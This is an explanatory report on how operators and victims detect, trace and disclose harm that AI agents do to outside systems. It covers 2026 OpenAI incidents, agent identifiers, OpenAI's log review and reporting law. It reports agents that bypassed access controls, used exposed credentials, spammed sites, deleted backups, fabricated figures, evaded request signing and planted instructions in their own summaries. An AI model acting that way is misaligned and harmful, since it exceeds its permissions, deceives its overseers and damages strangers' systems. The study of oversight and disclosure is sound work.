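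In tests that replayed recorded tool calls, Planarian added little to the time tasks took. It saved a statepoint after each call in the administration and database tests. It added 1% to the time for nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for a version that saved everything each time. On 16 software build and configuration tasks, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%. On 50 database tasks, where it had to restore both the local files and the database, it added 3%. Each database request took 1.3 times as long, but the requests were so short that this hardly affected the total time.

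This low overhead is a good reason to save state often, but it doesn't show what share of agents' mistakes Planarian could reverse. The prototype's proxy handles only SQL databases, so it can't undo an email or a payment. The tests also rolled back changes soon after they were made, in environments that nobody else was using. Planarian assumes that other customers don't alter the part of a service that the agent can see or change. In a shared database, restoring an old address after three weeks could overwrite a correction that a colleague had made since.

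A proxy like this between the hosting company's agent and its cloud account would have rejected the deletions, because deleting a backup is irreversible. That would have saved the shop's order database, but it would also have prevented the agent from doing its job.

A deletion tool that moves backups to a holding area and erases them after $W$ days would be more practical. The share of mistakes that surface before erasure would be $1 - e^{-W/m}$, the same as for repeated checks. With a 30-day hold and an average delay of 30 days, that is 63%. The shop's disk failed on day 23, so its backups would still have been there. The company would have paid for another month of storage for the 49 backups that really were duplicates.

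## How does an operator learn of harm done to someone else's systems?

An operator can hold deleted backups for a month in its own cloud account, but not on a stranger's server. When an agent does harm there, the evidence is usually split between two parties. The server's owner can see the effect, such as odd posts or a burst of traffic, but seldom knows that an agent caused it or who runs the agent. The operator has the agent's transcript, which may show only a web address and a success code.

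In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers who studied the wiki noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses tied to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had found the pages and shut the agents down. OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the activity because it didn't consider it a security incident (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*). Better detection at OpenAI would not have helped the moderators much, since the company seems to have known about the activity and not disclosed it.

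Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times, Fortune (2026) reported. The requests also left the agents' queries for FBI crime data, and one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read. A webmaster who saw the spike could easily have blamed a faulty search-engine crawler. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters report that independent investigators found several more sites with similar messages that OpenAI had not disclosed.

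### Matching the two sets of records

The two parties can connect an effect with a run only if something appears in both sets of records, such as a network address, a credential, an account name or a piece of text. Matching credentials and a server name connected OpenAI to the break-in at Hugging Face. Credentials are especially useful because two unrelated runs seldom use the same one, but a credential's owner may notice nothing odd when an agent uses it. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts at four other services during that incident. Each service could have mistaken the access for a customer logging in.

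A network address is weaker evidence. Hundreds of runs may share one, and an agent that works through another company's server leaves that company's address instead of its operator's. The time of the request can narrow the search. If an operator's agents send a site $\lambda$ requests per second, and the affected party can place the harmful request within a window of $w$ seconds, the expected number of unrelated requests in the window is

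$$m = \lambda w.$$

Suppose agents send the site 500 requests a day, evenly spread. A 10-second window contains about 0.06 unrelated requests on average, so a request that matches the reported time is probably the right one. If the report gives only "some time between two and three o'clock", the operator has about 21 unrelated requests to rule out. Real agents work in bursts, which raises both numbers. A useful report therefore gives the exact time and time zone, the page or account affected, and a copy of anything the agent left behind.

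### Agents that identify themselves

An affected party wouldn't have to work out whose agent caused the harm if the agent had identified its operator. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposed identifiers for agents as well as the activity logs described earlier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea. It proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others need, including whom to contact when the system malfunctions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds ways to tie an agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it.

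A website can't reliably identify an agent's operator from a name in a request header, because anyone can type "OpenAI" there. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses digital signatures. The operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. Its software signs parts of each web request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the request. This identifies the operator but not necessarily the run, so the operator also needs a run identifier that the website can quote in a complaint.

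That identifier creates a privacy problem. If an agent shows the same one to a pharmacy, a bank and a newspaper, the three can combine their records and follow the user from site to site. An operator could avoid this by computing a different pseudonym for every site,

$$p = H_K(\text{run} \,\|\, \text{site}),$$

where $H_K$ is a hash function that also takes a secret key $K$. The pharmacy and the bank then see unrelated values. If the pharmacy complains and quotes its value of $p$, the operator recomputes the pseudonym for each run that contacted the pharmacy and finds the match. This protects users of a large service fairly well. It does little for somebody who runs an agent at home under their own key, because the signature already identifies them.

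The more serious objection is that operators and agents can evade signing. Signatures provide no information about unsigned requests, and a malicious operator won't sign. Agents can also act through accounts they have created or credentials they have found, as several did in the summer's incidents. If a gateway adds the signature, the agent can't remove it while its traffic goes through the gateway, but any requests it manages to send by another route will be unsigned.

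Honest operators may also hesitate to identify their agents, since site owners who dislike bots can block the ones that identify themselves. Sites could encourage signing by accepting posts or bulk downloads only from signed agents. Identifiers would then be most useful for ordinary mistakes by cooperative operators. With an identifier, the gym whose booking system let an agent cancel a stranger's place could have written to the agent's operator the same day. Identifiers would have been much less useful against the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

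### Where to send a report

Knowing the operator's name doesn't help a victim much if nobody reads the messages they send. Websites can publish a security contact in a file called security.txt, a format standardised in 2022. The registries that allocate internet addresses also list contacts for reporting abuse. For an agent in a rented data centre, that contact will often be the cloud company, which has to forward the complaint to its customer.

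An operator needs a contact that an outsider can find from the agent's request, and someone who can search the network logs and transcripts when a report arrives. That person also has to take complaints seriously when they don't mention an agent, because the victim may blame a human intruder or a broken script.

The same problem arises when the operator finds the harm and has to reach the victim. OpenAI's notice to the Australian government went to a public mailbox.

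### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government agency Services Australia runs a website with statistics about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The agent gained access to non-public statistics on the site. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* dates the access to June 18.

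| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI's review finds the activity | About 58 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the Australian government | 84 |
| September 24, Australian time | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |
| September 28 | OpenAI publishes its own account | 102 |

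Detection took about eight weeks, and OpenAI took almost four more to tell the government. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay. To shorten the second, OpenAI mainly needed to decide sooner and find the right person to tell. *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Albanese complaining about both the date and the mailbox. The Australian side may have been slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

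The agent apparently read files without changing anything on the portal, so the evidence was in the portal's access log and OpenAI's transcript. In both records, a request for statistics on a statistics portal looks normal unless the reader knows which files are public. Services Australia knew which files were public but had no particular reason to examine this visitor. OpenAI had a record of the agent's steps but may not have known how Services Australia classified each file.

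The harm seems to have been small. Albanese said nobody believed the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and OpenAI's review reached a similar conclusion. But the incident could not prompt Services Australia to close the gap in its portal until the agency heard about it, and anyone else could have used the gap during those 84 days.

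OpenAI also notified three other Australian bodies, including a state crime statistics bureau, between September 10 and September 24. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to the Medicare portal and that the agents' interactions with the other sites involved public information. However, OpenAI wrote that its models accessed Australian government websites in ways "they were not authorised to", and did not exclude the other three bodies' sites.

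### OpenAI's search for other victims

The Medicare case came out of a much larger review of about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation logs. OpenAI is working backwards through the logs month by month, starting from the Hugging Face incident. It runs a broad search, narrows the results with three passes by AI reviewers, and gives what remains to human investigators. The work uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day.

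By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. According to the criteria Zahn quotes, OpenAI sends a notice if a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. In doubtful cases it leans towards sending one, even when it can't tell whether the data was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean a breach. The total still shows how many possible victims an operator can find by searching its own records. Most of these organisations had apparently not traced anything to OpenAI themselves.

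OpenAI sorts the activity into five categories, and an affected party would have a different chance of noticing each.

| OpenAI's category | What it means | What the affected party could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Access control bypass | Getting past a restriction on a page or file | Perhaps an unusual request in the access log |
| Use of exposed credentials | Using a password or key that someone left in public | A login that looks like the owner's |
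| Query or command injection | Sending input that the site runs as an instruction | Odd input or errors, if the site keeps them |
| Access to runtime internals | Reaching the inner workings of a running service | Often nothing without detailed logs |
| Agent spam | Posting on other people's sites | The posts themselves |

The last column is an inference from how such systems usually work, because OpenAI doesn't say how often the victims had noticed. Agent spam is the easiest to see but also to dismiss. Until September, OpenAI had no criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach.

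In some cases neither the victim nor the owner of the affected site was likely to notice the harm. OpenAI found 53 instances in which agents had posted images supplied by users to image-hosting sites, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The users were unlikely to come across the links, which were not publicly listed. The hosting companies received ordinary image files and could not tell that the uploader lacked permission. Only OpenAI could connect the images with the users, and it has since worked with the hosts to remove most of the images.

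A month into the review, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of Hugging Face. That is reassuring only if the filters rarely discard a real case. If the broad search and each of the three AI passes kept 90% of the real cases, and their mistakes were independent, about 66% ($0.9^4$) would reach a human investigator. More would get through if every stage missed the same cases.

Few operators have the resources to review 50 petabytes of logs, but most have less to review. A company with a few hundred runs a day could start by listing every outside system its agents contacted and checking the ones that no task required them to contact.

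### Which incidents become public?

On September 16, OpenAI published six incident reports and a framework for publishing more. The list had grown to nine by the time Playtech published the Romanian news report *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*. Unusually, the reports give both the date an incident occurred and the date OpenAI discovered it.

| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Detection delay |
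|---|---|---|---|
| A model used an exposed key while looking for revenue figures, then invented the figures | May 15 | May 25 | 10 days |
| A model added unrelated instructions to its own task summaries | July 18 | August 9 | 22 days |
| A model in training reached an outside chatbot | September 20 | September 20 | About 15 minutes |

The first two pairs of dates come from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, and the last case comes from Playtech. OpenAI expanded its monitoring over the summer, but the table is not clear evidence of progress, because the three cases involve different kinds of behaviour and the September monitor checked for attempts to reach the internet. Even then, the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

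In another case, from May 27, a model put a researcher's GitHub access token into a public repository. OpenAI's monitor flagged the run, but the researcher had already noticed. Three of the six original reports have the same discovery date, May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The shared date suggests that a single review found all three. If so, their detection delays depend on when OpenAI did that review.

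OpenAI's list of agent issues is a poor guide to how often agents harm outsiders. OpenAI itself says the reports are not a full account and don't measure frequency. It gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This is a sensible way to choose examples for other researchers, but a familiar kind of damage repeated at a hundred small organisations might get one entry or none.

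California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent doesn't always mean that it attacked anyone. These figures also aren't comparable with the number of OpenAI's notices, because one incident can affect many organisations or none. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

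Outside evaluators may soon be able to check more of an operator's evidence. OpenAI has agreed to give four research organisations access to its models and, where their work requires it, to its monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators will still depend on affected parties to learn of effects that OpenAI's records don't contain.

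### What a median of 70 days measures

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, has compiled a list of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

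This is not the detection delay, because it also includes the time a company spends investigating and deciding whether to publish:

$$T_{\text{disclosure}} = T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{investigation and decision}}.$$

The public learned of the Medicare portal incident after 98 days, and OpenAI learned of it after about 58. OpenAI took nine days to realise what had happened at Hugging Face and disclosed it a day later. Recording only the total delay doesn't show whether a company was slow to notice the harm or slow to disclose it. The total also isn't the sum of those two delays when outsiders publish first, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

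Operators therefore probably noticed most of the 59 incidents sooner than the disclosure dates suggest. But the ledger leaves out undisclosed incidents, which may include the slowest ones. It is also biased toward fast disclosure among recent incidents. Because it ends on October 30, it could include an incident that began in September only if the company disclosed it within 60 days, so every September case was disclosed faster than the median.

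Manifold also has a commercial interest, since alarming figures help sell its products. Anyone can check the ledger's dates against the public reports behind it, so the choice of what to count as an incident is a bigger concern. Several entries could come from one company's batch of disclosures, in which case a single decision to publish would affect the median several times.

Only 24% of the disclosures in the ledger fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. These findings may matter more to other operators, because a disclosure that omits the warning signs gives them much less information than Anthropic had when it searched its old runs.

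### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

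Several laws also require companies to report incidents.

| Law | Applies from | Who must report, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, the postponed high-risk dates | Providers of high-risk systems, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of a serious incident; sooner for deaths and critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, "without undue delay" |
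| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models, within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred |

The Medicare access would probably fall outside all four. An agent that looks up health spending is not obviously a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't apply even after the postponed dates. Article 55 doesn't depend on that classification, but it covers only serious incidents, which the Act defines by harms such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The Act also exempts much research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agent was running during internal training and evaluation.

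SB 53 has an even higher threshold. It defines a critical safety incident as one involving death or injury, the realisation of a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses broadly similar definitions. If an agent slowly corrupted a small company's customer records, the damage would meet none of these definitions, however long it lasted.

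Even if the harm were serious enough to require a report, the reporting periods would start only when the company became aware of the incident or determined that one had occurred. Under Article 73's 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare access by about the end of August, well before September 10. But the 58 days before OpenAI noticed the access would not have broken any deadline. A company that never searches its logs has little to report, and strict deadlines could even discourage companies from searching.

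These laws also require the reports to go to public authorities and impose no general duty to tell the organisation whose system the agent damaged. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, which helps when a customer notices something that the developer can't see. A stranger whose website an agent has damaged is not a deployer, so they have no such duty or channel. SB 53 requires California to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but to use it, the victim would first have to work out that a frontier model was involved.

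The logging rules have a similar gap. Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare case, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a minimum retention period for agents' logs, and most agents fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The AI Act also doesn't require the affected party to keep its own access log. If that log has been deleted by the time a notice arrives, the affected party can't independently check what the agent took.

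Australia is considering stricter rules. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report did not meet those requirements. In September, the government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in its reporting laws and determine whether OpenAI had broken any of them. Government sources told ABC that a breach was unlikely. The government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027.
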